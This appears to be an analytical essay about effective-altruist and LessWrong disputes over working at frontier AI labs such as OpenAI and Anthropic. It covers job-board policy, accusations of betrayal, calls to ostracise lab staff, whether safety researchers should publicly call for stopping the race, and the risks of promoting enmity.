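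In July 2024 the LessWrong user Raemon asked 80,000 Hours to stop listing OpenAI's jobs altogether. *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (Raemon, 2024) gave four main pieces of evidence. OpenAI had promised 20% of the computing power it then had to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people, but had supplied far less and then disbanded the team. It had used the secret agreements. Helen Toner, a former board member, had said that Altman misled the board. And several former employees had said, some publicly and some in private, that OpenAI's safety culture was not on track to handle AGI.

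Raemon accepted that some people might do good at OpenAI, but thought doing so required unusual skill and a clear plan, which a public job board can't select for. Raemon therefore proposed no longer giving OpenAI free recruiting help, while keeping some intellectual and diplomatic contact.

Conor Barnes, who ran the board, agreed that OpenAI had been significantly manipulative and said he had lost confidence that it would prioritise existential safety. But he didn't regard a listing as an endorsement of the employer. Since the news broke, the board had cut OpenAI's listings to information security and direct safety work, a small share of the company's vacancies. Barnes argued that even a reckless OpenAI would want to stop competitors stealing its models, and that the world benefits if it succeeds. He also thought good people could do important research even on a safety team with little political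 power.

Raemon found the security argument plausible but questioned the safety jobs more closely. One advertisement for an alignment researcher asked for people who wanted to push the frontiers of what language models could do, and Raemon put the chance that this was really a capabilities role at 60%. He asked how 80,000 Hours would know if OpenAI labelled unhelpful jobs "alignment". Barnes relied mainly on how the company described each team, and did not expect those descriptions to be straightforward lies. He said he might stop listing a team's jobs if it published no relevant safety research within about a year or changed its stated goal to put less emphasis on safety.

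On LessWrong, one participant said they would be shocked if OpenAI pushed people from the advertised role into capabilities research they didn't want to do. The commenter Elizabeth expected a more gradual process, in which an employer keeps asking for work slightly further from safety and an entry-level engineer can refuse only so many times. She mentioned a friend who had been convinced that their alignment work at OpenAI was good but who, a few months after leaving, was aghast at concerns they had earlier dismissed. Another participant was 55% confident that a safety role at OpenAI had much to do with existential safety, but only 25% confident that it did more good than harm.

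Elizabeth also asked what the listing achieved. Everyone in the field has heard of OpenAI, so someone who learns of its jobs only from 80,000 Hours is probably not well placed to help. She thought the listing would mainly persuade people who were undecided, by suggesting that 80,000 Hours approved. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed dividing the board into employers that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse and a wider list of jobs that might do good. He thought many readers took a listing as an endorsement, but said he would reconsider if a survey found that fewer than 10% did. The participants had no survey, so this central claim about readers remained a plausible guess.

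Linda Linsefors, who organises AI safety groups, considered boycotting 80,000 Hours until it put warning labels on these jobs, and telling other organisers to do the same. The boycott would have penalised an organisation that builds no AI for helping a lab recruit. Another participant worried that threats like hers would push 80,000 Hours to defend itself instead of weighing the arguments, but also thought the community had been far too warm towards OpenAI. Barnes rewrote the board's disclaimers within days of the original post but kept the jobs listed.

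### The policy by late 2026

80,000 Hours rewrote its guide *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* in August 2024. The original summary said that "many" roles had high potential to reduce risk and listed the chance to shape a lab's approach as an advantage. The new summary says "some" roles, and the guide warns that hoping to influence a company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason for joining.

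80,000 Hours still recommends jobs in safety research, security, some governance work, and policy on when a model is safe to release. It advises against most other jobs, from model training to sales and human resources, unless the reader trusts the company's leadership enough to "feel awesome" about helping it succeed. This advice is much less favourable to non-safety roles than Hilton's defence of them six months earlier. Barnes later told a critic that the job board's policy was not to list capabilities roles at frontier companies. He also said it wouldn't list a harmful job in the hope that a kinder person would do less damage in it.

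In September 2026 the guide still named the leading companies "as of summer 2024", so readers choosing between labs were relying on a two-year-old assessment. 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), published that July, says that staff had removed senior and mid-career jobs unrelated to transformative AI but kept junior ones because they build career capital. Other parts of the movement still help OpenAI recruit. In June 2026 the effective altruism *Opportunities Board* listed a $325,000 job on OpenAI's Preparedness team, forecasting catastrophic risks from its models.

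### Terms for good standing

80,000 Hours had in effect adopted a conditional norm that judged each role separately, so it still approved of working at OpenAI as a security engineer but not as a salesperson. Raemon wanted to judge the company too, and tried to describe how OpenAI could regain good standing. agrippa had asked individuals for pledges, but Raemon thought OpenAI had broken too many commitments for another promise to count.

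Raemon looked for sacrifices that OpenAI would be very unlikely to make if it were only exploiting the community's goodwill. Altman's departure would be one. Failing that, other senior leaders could admit what had gone wrong, hold Altman accountable, and say what evidence would make them change their plans for building larger models. Raemon gave little weight to a new safety team or a promise to take part in safety tests, since OpenAI could do the minimum needed to look good.

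Together with the advice in the guide, these ideas suggest the following terms.

| Who | Condition | What outsiders can check | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Give safety teams the resources it promised | Little, unless staff disclose it | Count product work as safety work |
| Lab | Leave former staff free to criticise it | Whether they say they are free | Keep the agreements secret |
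| Lab | Publish safety research | The papers | Publish work that mainly improves products |
| Employee | Work only on safety or security | The job description | Let the duties drift |
| Employee | Be ready to resign | Nothing until it happens | Keep postponing the decision |

A condition for good standing separates careful labs from careless ones only if meeting it is worthwhile for careful labs but not for careless ones. Suppose good standing saves a lab $5 million a year in recruitment. Both kinds of lab will pay $3 million for a small team that publishes papers, and neither will give up computing power worth $200 million. Requiring labs to release former staff from secrecy agreements is more promising, because this does little harm to a lab with nothing to hide and may do great harm to one with a scandal. But OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their practices under public pressure, so releasing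 former staff doesn't necessarily show that a lab is careful.

Employees may value their friends' respect more than a rich company values a job listing, so the norm, like agrippa's proposal, would mostly affect people who already belong to the community.

No one has clear authority to judge whether a lab or employee has met such terms. 80,000 Hours makes that judgment by default each time it accepts or rejects a vacancy. Habryka compared it to a rating agency, which fails at its main job if it can't give bad ratings. He recalled the harm that followed when people trusted the movement's good opinion of FTX's founder. Cotton-Barratt largely agreed with the comparison but wanted criticism to be courteous, because small disputes can become large ones when all sides are blunt.

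This judge also has a conflict of interest, which the guide discloses in a note. The judge's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The funder's cofounder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. These exchanges show no sign that the conflict affected a listing, but anyone who loses good standing under the rule could reasonably raise it.

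An independent scorecard would avoid that problem, but a company can compare well with its competitors on published safety measures and still have broken the promises that matter most to someone deciding whether to work there. When 80,000 Hours updated its guide in 2024, AI Lab Watch, which scores the companies' public conduct on safety, ranked OpenAI second only to Anthropic. Raemon had asked that summer for OpenAI to be removed from the job board.

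## From 2025: Broken friendships and the demand that lab staff speak or leave

In April 2025 the argument moved from the job board, which helped strangers get jobs at the labs, to three people who had worked in the community's own network and left to speed up AI. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil had been at Epoch, a research group that measures trends in AI and had received money from Open Philanthropy. Their new company, Mechanize, builds simulated workplaces, tests and training data that help AI models learn to do people's jobs. The founders want to automate the whole economy as soon as possible because they expect this to raise living standards greatly.

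Holly Elmore, who campaigns with PauseAI to halt the development of more powerful AI, called Barnett a "sellout and traitor" on X. Barnett complained about this on the Effective Altruism Forum. He said he still considered himself an effective altruist because he believed in using evidence to improve the world and in giving weight to foreigners and animals. He said he disagreed with most members only about whether AI should arrive sooner or later.

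### What the founders of Mechanize owed

Calling someone a traitor implies that they broke an obligation, and people on the Forum looked for one. Epoch had asked for donations and advertised jobs on the Forum. Michael Dickens wrote that Barnett had taken money from people who wanted to slow AI down and was allegedly using the results to speed it up. Chris Leong, another critic of Mechanize, pointed out that the funders had actually wanted to understand AI trends better without accidentally helping developers. Dickens corrected his comment and added that Besiroglu, as a cofounder of Epoch, was probably more to blame than Barnett.

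Barnett replied that Mechanize had separate funding and didn't plan to meaningfully use benchmarks, data or tools from his earlier jobs. He thought it absurd that employees should owe permanent loyalty to the opinions of whoever once funded their employer. Leong thought the word "meaningfully" gave Barnett a lot of leeway, and said the community had already been too trusting of OpenAI and FTX.

Barnett's defenders said he had never promised to act otherwise and had not betrayed the cause, because he had never joined it. He had argued publicly against slowing AI for at least two and a half years. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, considered it a fair trade between people whose values partly overlapped, and thought the founders had gained little from Epoch's funders beyond skills and reputation. Another participant thought people who accept substantial help have a temporary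 duty not to work for the other side, but would probably have said Barnett had not broken it.

The charge of treachery looks weak, because nobody pointed to a promise Barnett had broken and he had been unusually open about his views. Punishing him would teach other sceptics at safety-funded organisations to keep quiet. But Leong's main complaint was that Mechanize had damaged trust that other people rely on, which didn't depend on a broken promise. A funder who wants forecasters with varied opinions now has to wonder which of them will use the experience to build AI faster, so honest sceptics may find it harder to get hired.

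Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that he supported faster AI on balance and had become more sceptical of the risks, though his staff held a range of views. He said he selfishly wanted his family to benefit, and that it might matter a great deal to his older relatives whether explosive growth came in 10 years or 20. One participant recalled that in February 2023 Epoch had been raising money to last until September 2025, and suggested that it might have a duty to offer back what it hadn't spent if donors would not have given so far ahead had they known its views would change. Someone else asked whether 80,000 Hours would then owe refunds for its turn towards AI. The first participant admitted that Epoch's donors had arguably received the forecasts they paid for.

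Some of the anger was unrelated to promises. Barnett called the dispute a measured, academic disagreement, and a critic answered that he was no longer just writing posts but had started a company. Society can let philosophers argue that existence is bad on balance and still arrest serial killers. Separating argument from action protects debate while letting people judge conduct, but they still have to decide whether the conduct is harmful, and Barnett disputed that it was. An investor in Mechanize thought economically useful AI was much less worrying than the "geniuses in a data center" the big labs were pursuing. A critic doubted that anyone could automate the whole economy without also speeding up the race to superintelligence.

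The thread also became an argument about Elmore. Nanda thought her tweet was unreasonable and said it made him think less of her, not of Barnett. Marcus Abramovitch said that effective altruists often regarded PauseAI as fringe. He thought Elmore frequently broke their norms of discussion, while they followed them and usually didn't respond in kind. Others replied that she had organised effective altruists at Harvard and written one of the Forum's most influential posts. Leong found it hard to condemn her for saying what many people felt, though he avoided the word "traitor" because it turns one action into a permanent trait. If Abramovitch was right, many members saw the group that the community's harshest critic of lab staff belonged to as fringe, even as several told a man who had founded an AI company that he still belonged.

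### A farewell and a poll with 39 votes

On 9 April, shortly before the Mechanize dispute, Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, told anyone who hoped to influence a frontier lab from within that they were deluded and should quit. One reader said the claim that corruption is inevitable didn't match their impression of people at the labs, but thought it was useful for staff to consider that they might be a supervillain's henchmen. Another suggested that people underestimate how much money and prestige change their beliefs, and overestimate their own influence on others. If so, people who try to influence a lab from within will usually overestimate their chances of success.

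In her farewell to the Forum, Elmore called herself a hypocrite for telling people they couldn't change an AI company from within while she kept trying to change effective altruism from within. She said she would no longer go to parties where she had to be nice to lab staff, and told them, "If you work for an AI lab, we will not be friends". She said they could still contact her if they had damaging information or needed help leaving.

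Elmore posted her farewell on or before 14 May 2025, since a copy of her comments saved that day includes one she wrote beneath it. She had said that nobody would hear from her account again, but on 13 June she complained in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* of a "serious courage problem" among effective altruists, who she thought were afraid of losing legitimacy if they opposed the companies.

Her farewell drew a reply from a donor who had given PauseAI $30,000, partly because of her earlier posts. The donor agreed that effective altruists developing AI should stop, but thought it unwise to write off supporters along with them. Someone else agreed with the donor, saying that only 5% of Forum users surveyed wanted to accelerate AI.

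That figure comes from *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, a Forum post that received 39 votes on this question. The post gives the results as percentages, and the number of votes is calculated from them.

| Preferred policy | Share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 13% | 5 |
| Pause AI now in some form | 26% | 10 |
| Pause at a particular event or threshold | 21% | 8 |
| Some other regulation | 31% | 12 |
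| Neutral | 5% | 2 |
| Accelerate AI in a safe US lab | 5% | 2 |

The 5% was two people, and the option they chose was narrower than acceleration in general. The pollster warned that the voters were a tiny subset of effective altruists and that the sample could be heavily biased. Even in a random sample, two votes out of 39 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 17%. A reader of *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* had complained that most of the movement's money and power was on the side of racing to superintelligence. The pollster replied with the same results, but conceded that typical Forum users might not represent the people with the money and power.

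The poll also didn't address Elmore's accusation. Another reader of her farewell explained that she was mainly condemning people who think the labs have at least a 10% chance of killing everyone and still befriend lab staff or take lab salaries. Such a person could vote for a pause. The LessWrong version, *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, did cover conduct. Its roughly 30 voters agreed fairly strongly that it was okay to work on safety at a lab, whether or not the lab was one of the safer ones, and to pay for AI but not to invest in it. That is better evidence that Elmore was in a minority, though the sample is just as poor.

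She continued to criticise people by name. According to *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*, when the researcher Joe Carlsmith announced in November 2025 that he was moving from Coefficient Giving to Anthropic, she replied with one word, "Sellout". She told Shapira in the interview *Holly Elmore Exposes AI Doom Enablers* that nobody who worked at Anthropic could be serious about safety.

Another member left less angry but similarly distrustful. He wrote that he had gone to two of the community's conferences in a last attempt to salvage something, and most people he pressed there admitted they wanted money and power. A woman he met on a dating app thought AI was dangerous and likely to worsen inequality, but wanted a job at Anthropic to secure her share of the future before it was too late. His hands stopped shaking after he left nearly all the group chats and broke off many friendships.

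A reader replied that most effective altruists don't work on AI at all, and that those working directly on poverty or animal welfare generally earn little. The reply is fair, and a few conversations can't establish why thousands of people took their jobs. But his departure is a downside of the charitability norm, as was agrippa's avoidance of gatherings in earlier years.

### Everyone at the labs, or only those who build the frontier

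In mid-2025 Nate Soares wrote an essay urging people who fear AI to speak about the danger with more courage. Geoffrey Miller, who had predicted a moral backlash two years earlier, replied that courage about technical risks wasn't enough. He wanted people to call the industry's leaders, staff, investors and defenders evil, including the labs' safety staff, whose work he considered mostly public relations. After months of shame and ostracism, he said, lab staff should get a chance to redeem themselves by blowing the whistle on their employers and joining the opposition.

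Miller's new argument was that staying friendly with lab staff will make the community look as if it doesn't believe its own warning. Parents denounce anyone who threatens their children, and the community says the labs might kill everyone's children. This is a serious problem for the charitability norm, since outsiders do judge sincerity by behaviour. However, it shows only that people should object visibly. Someone who protests outside a lab's office is hard to accuse of insincerity, even if they have friends who work there.

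Several readers agreed that the work was terrible but wouldn't condemn the workers as people. One cited a story from the Talmud in which a rabbi prays for some local hooligans to die, and his wife corrects him by saying that the psalm asks for sins to cease, not sinners. This reader was happy to tell a researcher that their work was evil, but thought that calling the researcher evil would prevent gradual changes of mind. Another, who had brought his mother to protests at the companies, believed that lab staff were committing an atrocity. But he doubted that most of them were evil, and said that anyone who wrongly ostracized a person would owe them a great deal. He asked Miller for a guide to taking a firm moral stand without immediately losing all one's friends. Miller answered that a decade of mutual respect and open communication had failed, and that high pay was leading people to ignore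 their own doubts.

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, was among the people Miller wanted to stigmatize. Other readers had already brought up the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, at first to work out what "evil" means. Barak, much of whose extended family was killed in the Holocaust, found the comparison abhorrent. He said the thread did not make him want to deal with people who held such views, and he doubted that stigmatizing people would work. He is only one person, and someone under attack has reason to call the attack ineffective. Still, he took AI risk seriously and read the forum by choice, so the thread was alienating someone who had been willing to listen.

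Another reader worried that it was too early to call people evil, because the accusation forces onlookers to decide which side is behaving badly, and they may decide against a movement that few people support. Miller pointed to polls in which most of the public already worried about AI, and thought those people only needed to learn that they were the majority. Others disputed the reader's comparison with militant vegans, since vegans accuse nearly everyone they hope to persuade, while condemning AI researchers implicates far fewer people.

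Miller and Oliver Habryka came closer to agreement after Miller gave a talk at a conservative conference later that year. Habryka favoured stigma, regulation and financial pressure against those responsible for building AGI or superintelligence. He opposed applying these to people merely associated with AI, such as engineers who work on self-driving cars or people trying to stop AGI. He said the public would never perfectly understand who caused what, but the movement could at least help it target the right people more accurately. Miller largely agreed, and said he had no objection to narrow AI such as driverless cars or better matchmaking apps.

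If every job in AI carries stigma, the stigma no longer gives people a reason to leave the worst ones. Suppose an engineer can earn $500,000 a year at a frontier lab or $300,000 at a self-driving car company, and would give up $250,000 a year to avoid stigma. If only the lab job carries stigma, it is worth $250,000 to the engineer, who moves to the car company. If both jobs carry it, they are worth $250,000 and $50,000, and the engineer stays at the lab.

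The two men agreed on the easy cases. Miller had already said that "responsible" includes safety researchers at frontier labs, whose work may make a model both less dangerous and easier to sell, but neither man settled that question in that exchange.

### Whether safety staff must say the race should stop

Soares argued in a long exchange with Nanda that lab researchers should say so if they believe the world would do better to stop everyone, including their own employer. He thought politicians hear that very differently from a statement that there is a lot of risk. Several elected officials had told him they had noticed that the labs never ask for everyone to be shut down.

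Nanda doubted that a handful of safety researchers would make any difference when eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton were already warning of the danger and the companies' chief executives wouldn't go that far. He would be shocked if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, could be persuaded to speak. Soares thought even 12 respected people inside one lab would change what their colleagues felt able to discuss.

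Both could be right about the numbers, because the effect depends on how many people are waiting for others to speak first. Suppose 100 employees privately want a stop. Twelve will say so whatever happens, the next will speak once 12 have spoken, the next once 13 have, and so on until all 100 have spoken. If only 11 are willing to start, the rest stay silent, because the next person is waiting for 12. Nobody in the exchange knew how many colleagues the employees at any lab would need to hear from before speaking.

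They agreed that speaking up inside the company was valuable. Nanda preferred it, suggesting memos and posts in widely read internal channels, because managers would see these without the company being embarrassed in the press. They disagreed about public appearances. Nanda thought large companies generally let staff talk to journalists or podcasters if the press office trusts them not to cause a damaging headline, and often require the right to edit a podcast. He thought someone who called for a halt would probably lose that permission, but might lose their job only if they repeatedly ignored instructions. He therefore said only true things in public and avoided topics on which he couldn't say anything worthwhile. He was sad that some viewers of his recent interview might assume he was saying everything he thought.

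Soares thought the harm was that listeners hear cheerful researchers describe their alignment ideas and conclude that scientists have the problem under control. He wanted only a friendly aside before or after the technical discussion, and compared it to the Roman senator Cato's habit of ending speeches with a call to destroy Carthage. If a company withdrew permission over such a remark, Soares would consider that "alignmentwashing", his word for safety-washing. He thought researchers there should consider leaving and saying why, and believed they could do similar or better work elsewhere, perhaps at Anthropic, where at least one researcher could apparently say such things and keep his job.

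Nanda thought Soares was inferring too much from a media policy. The press office exists to protect the company's image, while other people decide which training methods to use or whether to go ahead with a dangerous release, and he hoped to influence those people. Media appearances were a small part of his work. He feared that public criticism would make senior managers see safety researchers as radical troublemakers, and believed this had already happened to some extent after the departures and boardroom conflict at OpenAI. One reader took that as evidence against trying to influence a lab from inside. If a lab's leaders would trust its safety staff less because some of them stated their beliefs, the staff's influence is fragile and may disappear when they need to oppose something the leaders want.

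Soares also argued that alignment researchers help to excuse the race, so policymakers would be alarmed if they all resigned together. Nanda expected the companies to cope, because many other employees, most of whom don't think much about AGI, work on getting models to do what users want, and a company could easily present their work to politicians as alignment. If he is right, one safety researcher's resignation does little to make a lab look less responsible. A lab could then also look responsible without employing anyone who worries about catastrophe, so having an alignment team should reassure outsiders very little.

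Richard Ngo, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, said he used to agree with Nanda but now agreed with Soares. He had come to think that very few people who worry about bad publicity are acting on their own beliefs, and that almost everyone watches what everyone else watches. He concluded that quiet influence achieves little in the long run and may even strengthen the taboo against honesty. At OpenAI he had felt a vague fear of speaking publicly, even during a period when he hardly cared whether he stayed. He suggested looking for actions for which firing someone would make the company's leaders look unjust, so that even the punishment would help.

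As evidence, Ngo said that the change in opinion after ChatGPT had swept away the quiet approach in Washington. A reader objected that people had reacted to a product they could try, not to a few brave speakers, and said that a change caused by the 2023 open letters about AI would have been better evidence. The objection is sound, so Ngo's best support is his own experience, which suggests that a lab can keep people quiet without threatening them. That makes it harder to learn what staff believe from what they say in public.

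### Samin's case against Anthropic

Soares had mentioned Anthropic as a better place to work because it seemed to tolerate frank employees. Others thought the community gave the company far too much credit. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* criticized 80,000 Hours for still recommending Anthropic to engineers even though the company now sold models to Amazon and the military. In November 2025 Mikhail Samin argued at length that Anthropic was untrustworthy. He wrote mainly for people who worked there or were thinking of joining, and asked them to judge the company by its record.

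Samin first described how Dario Amodei had given several people the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier of capabilities. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, had understood this as a commitment, and Samin reported that the FTX executive Nishad Singh had too. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said it outperformed its peers. Some employees said that staying behind the frontier had only ever been a strategy. Raemon had earlier listed possible explanations, from listeners reading too much into Amodei's words to deliberate deception, and argued that even an honest misunderstanding was serious when a company was raising money to build something so dangerous.

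The strongest evidence concerned written policy. In October 2023 Anthropic promised to plan for a pause in training in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it will take as its models improve. It dropped the promise from later versions without mentioning the removal in the list of changes. In May 2025, a week before a release that would trigger stricter security rules, Anthropic narrowed the requirement to protect its models from theft by employees. Samin also cited the secret non-disparagement agreements and Jack Clark's claim that a New York bill's fines threatened smaller companies, although the bill covered only models trained with more than $100 million of computing power.

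He also accused Anthropic of trying to weaken and even kill SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. By his count, legislators fully met five of the nine requests in Anthropic's letter and partly met three, but the company still didn't formally support the final version, which the governor vetoed. An employee on Anthropic's alignment team called the charge of weakening the bill complicated and the charge of trying to kill it false. The employee said the company had tried to replace a strong bill that couldn't pass with a weaker one that could.

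Samin argued that if Anthropic's leaders were simply learning, some of their changes of mind would have made the company more cautious, but nearly all made it less cautious. If six changes were each equally likely to go either way, all six would loosen a commitment only one time in 64. But critics choose their examples, and a critic could find six loosened commitments at a company that had made 20 changes, half of them in each direction. Competition could also push every change the same way without anyone lying, though a commitment that gives way to competition offers little protection.

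The evidence was uneven. Anyone can check the policy documents, but several claims about private lobbying relied on anonymous sources. Samin also removed a quotation attributed to an Anthropic employee after a reader pointed out that it was another person's recollection of a conversation.

Ngo had sided with Soares on speaking out, but he objected to how Samin had written the case. He disclosed that about two-thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares. He agreed that Anthropic had done various shady things and that somebody should collect them, but thought "untrustworthy" was too vague without a comparison to other companies. He wanted fewer accusations, each with solid evidence and a clear standard that Anthropic had failed to meet. Such accusations would suit a conditional norm better, because a company can do little about a general judgment of its character but can correct a specific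 failure.

Another commenter suggested that Anthropic's leaders probably meant well but had biased beliefs, reported things selectively under pressure, and sometimes failed to follow through. He argued that a plot to deceive employees would be hard to sustain because many of them had quit OpenAI in protest. Samin said this was closer to his view than a summary in which the leaders had secretly abandoned the mission. A third commenter thought many Anthropic staff trusted their leaders too much, but that it was probably good that the company had pushed the frontier. He also saw a big problem unrelated to honesty, which was that the leaders worried much less about misalignment than he did and so might carry on when the evidence was ambiguous.

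Several readers attributed the dispute to disagreement about how likely catastrophe is. They reasoned that a company that competes hard and does good safety research looks valuable if catastrophe is fairly unlikely, but that if catastrophe is likely, the same company has helped raise the standard every rival must reach. One reader objected that this missed the point, because a company can do more good than harm and still make statements that nobody should take at face value.

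Samin asked people considering jobs outside safety to examine the evidence first, and asked current staff to consider stopping capabilities work or to press for stronger governance. The alignment employee still thought that working at Anthropic, even outside safety, was a great way to contribute. He had written down red lines that would make him resign. According to a reader, one of them was losing trust in the leadership's integrity. The reader asked whether his staying meant that, as far as he knew, the leaders had never lied about anything substantial. The reader had worked for many chief executives who occasionally lied, and thought it would be reasonable for the employee not to resign over a lie alone.

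## 2026: Censure, enmity and lab staff who speak out

The Anthropic employee who wrote down his red lines would keep working only for leaders whose integrity he trusted. Honesty was also the main test in a LessWrong exchange under a post by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Participants discussed a comment by Sam Marks of Anthropic about discussions of specific topics on the site, and whether social censure (open disapproval of a person) belongs in them. Marks hadn't linked to any examples, so one participant wasn't sure they all had the same cases in mind.

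### Candour from leaders, patience with staff

Another participant wanted to keep censure out of technical discussion on LessWrong. If a lab researcher posts a method for catching a deceptive model, for example, the replies should be about whether the method works. The participant did not say how to treat the researcher elsewhere.

On that wider subject, the participant thought that imposing social penalties on people might be productive, but that treating them as morally reprehensible probably wouldn't be when no widespread norm forbids what they are doing. In the participant's view, no strong norm forbids people from speeding up a technology that might annihilate humanity, as long as they believe their own contribution is good for the world. But strong norms do forbid them from hiding that they are doing this or understating the risk as they see it. The participant concluded that the leaders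 of AI companies break an existing norm unless they have been frank about their views, but that ordinary employees mostly don't.

People can apply this standard without agreeing about how dangerous AI is. Somebody who thinks AI is safe can still object to an executive who tells friends one thing and legislators another. But the standard doesn't cover the conduct that agrippa complained about. As 307th pointed out, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei have all said publicly that the risk is real. A leader who says so often enough would meet the standard while training ever larger models.

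The participant who had wanted examples thought this was confused. When society doesn't keep track of people's ethics, they argued, individuals have to do it themselves, and norms change partly because some people start to enforce better ones in spaces they have built. Their example was someone who announces that they will punish lying in their own life and business, whatever society tolerates. That would have drawbacks, but it could inspire others and attract a network of trustworthy people. They also worried that treating every disagreement about AI as an honest mistake had been an effective way to hide real conflicts.

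The first participant answered that refusing to work with liars was a social penalty, and that they had never ruled out social penalties. So the two were closer than they had sounded, and their remaining disagreement was about moral condemnation. The example of lying also makes early enforcement look easier than it would be for AI. Most people can recognise a lie, and a business owner can avoid liars without anyone else's help, but someone who wants to avoid capabilities researchers first has to decide who counts as one.

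### The case against promoting enmity

A 2026 LessWrong post, *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, objects to hostility because it might damage relations between powerful groups. The post distinguishes enmity from conflict, since people in a conflict may still be looking for a solution that suits both sides, but enemies generally aren't. If someone keeps announcing that two groups are enemies, the groups may come to believe it, stop looking for agreements, and end up using their capabilities, including their AI systems, to destroy each other.

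The post grades five ways in which an imaginary speaker, Alice, might talk about the leaders of two groups in a tense relationship.

| Strength | What Alice does |
|---|---|
| None | Privately tells someone who asks that she isn't sure whether the leaders hate each other |
| Minimal | Tells one unconnected colleague, once, that they basically do |
| Weak | Tells a few colleagues who have connections to the groups |
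| Moderate | Says in a meeting with both groups that they obviously want to destroy each other |
| Strong | Tells one leader, in a prominent social media post, that the other hates them and wants to destroy them |

Alice could hold the same belief in all five cases. The scale measures who hears her and how forcefully she puts it, so the argument is much stronger against public denunciation than against quiet distance. A host who stops inviting an engineer would be near the bottom of the scale, while Miller's proposal to call the industry's staff and investors evil would be near the top.

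The author guessed that perhaps hundreds of people promoted enmity around AI to some degree, but much of the evidence came from private conversations. The public example was a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, that the leaders of AI companies would throw him away like used toilet paper if they could. The author was struck that nobody in the top replies asked whether it was wise to encourage hostility between military leaders and AI developers.

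Several readers answered that enmity is often one-sided, and that if the labs already treat governments or the public as obstacles, people who keep treating the labs as partners will lose. On this view, Yudkowsky was warning the weaker party. Another reader added that when only one side is hostile, the other can gain by returning the hostility, because this gives the aggressor a reason to negotiate. Another pointed out that a group can do harm while sincerely believing it is doing good, and that the people it harms may organise faster if they are angry.

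The author agreed that warning people about their enemies can help them, but thought Yudkowsky had also been stirring up hostility towards Hegseth and Amodei. A reader who reread the post disagreed, and thought it addressed political leaders in general. Another participant, who accepted much of the one-sided argument, still listed three drawbacks of mutual hostility: it would be harder to show the people doing harm that they were wrong, some of the retaliation would serve no purpose, and the angry group might lose.

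The other main objection was about truth. One reader gave the example of Altman and Amodei, whose relationship they thought had obviously gone beyond ordinary competition. Policymakers attend summits, and researchers write AI governance plans, on the assumption that lab heads can work together about as well as other business leaders. If they can't, people who avoid saying so to keep the peace are letting others rely on a false assumption. This reader also thought that a community that holds truth-seeking sacred would lose its members' trust if it started choosing its words for their effect.

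An example with invented numbers shows how the two arguments fit together. Two labs are considering a joint pause. Each gains 10 units if both keep to it and loses 40 if the other secretly carries on, so a leader should agree only if the chance of cheating is below 20%. Suppose hostile talk raises a leader's estimate from 15% to 25%, and the leader refuses. If the true chance was 10%, the talk prevented an agreement worth 5 units on average. If it was 50%, the talk prevented an average loss of 15. Whether the talk helps or harms depends on whether it moves the estimate towards the truth, so someone who only wants to reduce hostility can do as much damage as someone who only wants to increase it.

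One reader rejected the whole approach, writing that people who insist on building something likely to destroy the human race are enemies, and that others have to stop them as they would stop a scientist who experimented on people without consent. Another reader agreed that someone should stop them but objected to making the accusation part of their identity. Researchers who are told they are murderers may decide they have nothing left to lose morally, and friends who might have talked them out of the work may conclude that talking is useless. This second reader suggested that "mass manslaughterer" would at least be more accurate. The first reader thought the accusation was worth the risk if it made even one person quit.

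The same thread shows how this language sounds to people outside the movement. One reader objected to calling people evil over a disagreement about risk, and said it repelled AI researchers, who were bound to suspect that their critics were "probably not averse to killing them." Nobody in the discussion had proposed violence, and another participant replied that the complaint rested on one commenter, whom most readers had disagreed with. But a researcher who reads that someone must stop people like them, by force if necessary, can't easily tell whether the writer means a law or an attack. The researcher may then avoid people who only wanted to talk, including a participant who had offered to explain kindly to anyone in capabilities research why they should stop.

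### Whether LessWrong was too friendly to OpenAI

In another LessWrong exchange, a critic of the labs defended a milder kind of enmity, in which people would be quicker to regard an organisation as an enemy but stay polite and professional with everyone in it. They thought LessWrong's members should have treated OpenAI this way, but had instead supported all three leading labs. As evidence they cited Yudkowsky's introduction of Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, Christiano's work at OpenAI, and the founding of Anthropic.

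An opponent denied that the community had been enthusiastic about OpenAI, and linked to an old discussion to show that opinion was mixed. The critic found that the most popular answer there advised people who took safety seriously to consider working at OpenAI. The second most popular expressed uncertainty about the company but approval of the safety research it funded. The opponent replied that advice about where to work is weak evidence of whether a company does good overall. But OpenAI needed recruits more than anything else from the community, so in practice the critic had the stronger argument.

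They also disagreed about when writers should have to cite sources. The opponent thought anyone whose writing will make readers think worse of a real person or organisation should cite sources as a journalist would. The critic called this demand selective because nobody asks for sources before praising a company, and said it leaves the community with too high an opinion of everyone. The opponent said they might agree that LessWrong should be more negative about OpenAI, but that careful criticism does more damage than careless criticism. Asking for the same evidence before praising a lab as before attacking it would meet both concerns, though neither of them suggested this.

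The critic claimed that enmity would have helped people see what was coming, because anyone who thought of OpenAI as an enemy in a race would have expected it to turn all its research into products, including the research it called safety. That expectation was reasonable, but it doesn't require enmity. People can expect any company to use whatever helps it, including an employer they like.

### Ngo's second thoughts

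Four years after agrippa proposed ostracism, somebody returned to the thread and asked for thoughts. Ngo conceded that agrippa had been closer to right, and asked how people could be so sure that alignment research was extremely good and capabilities research extremely bad if they couldn't tell the two apart.

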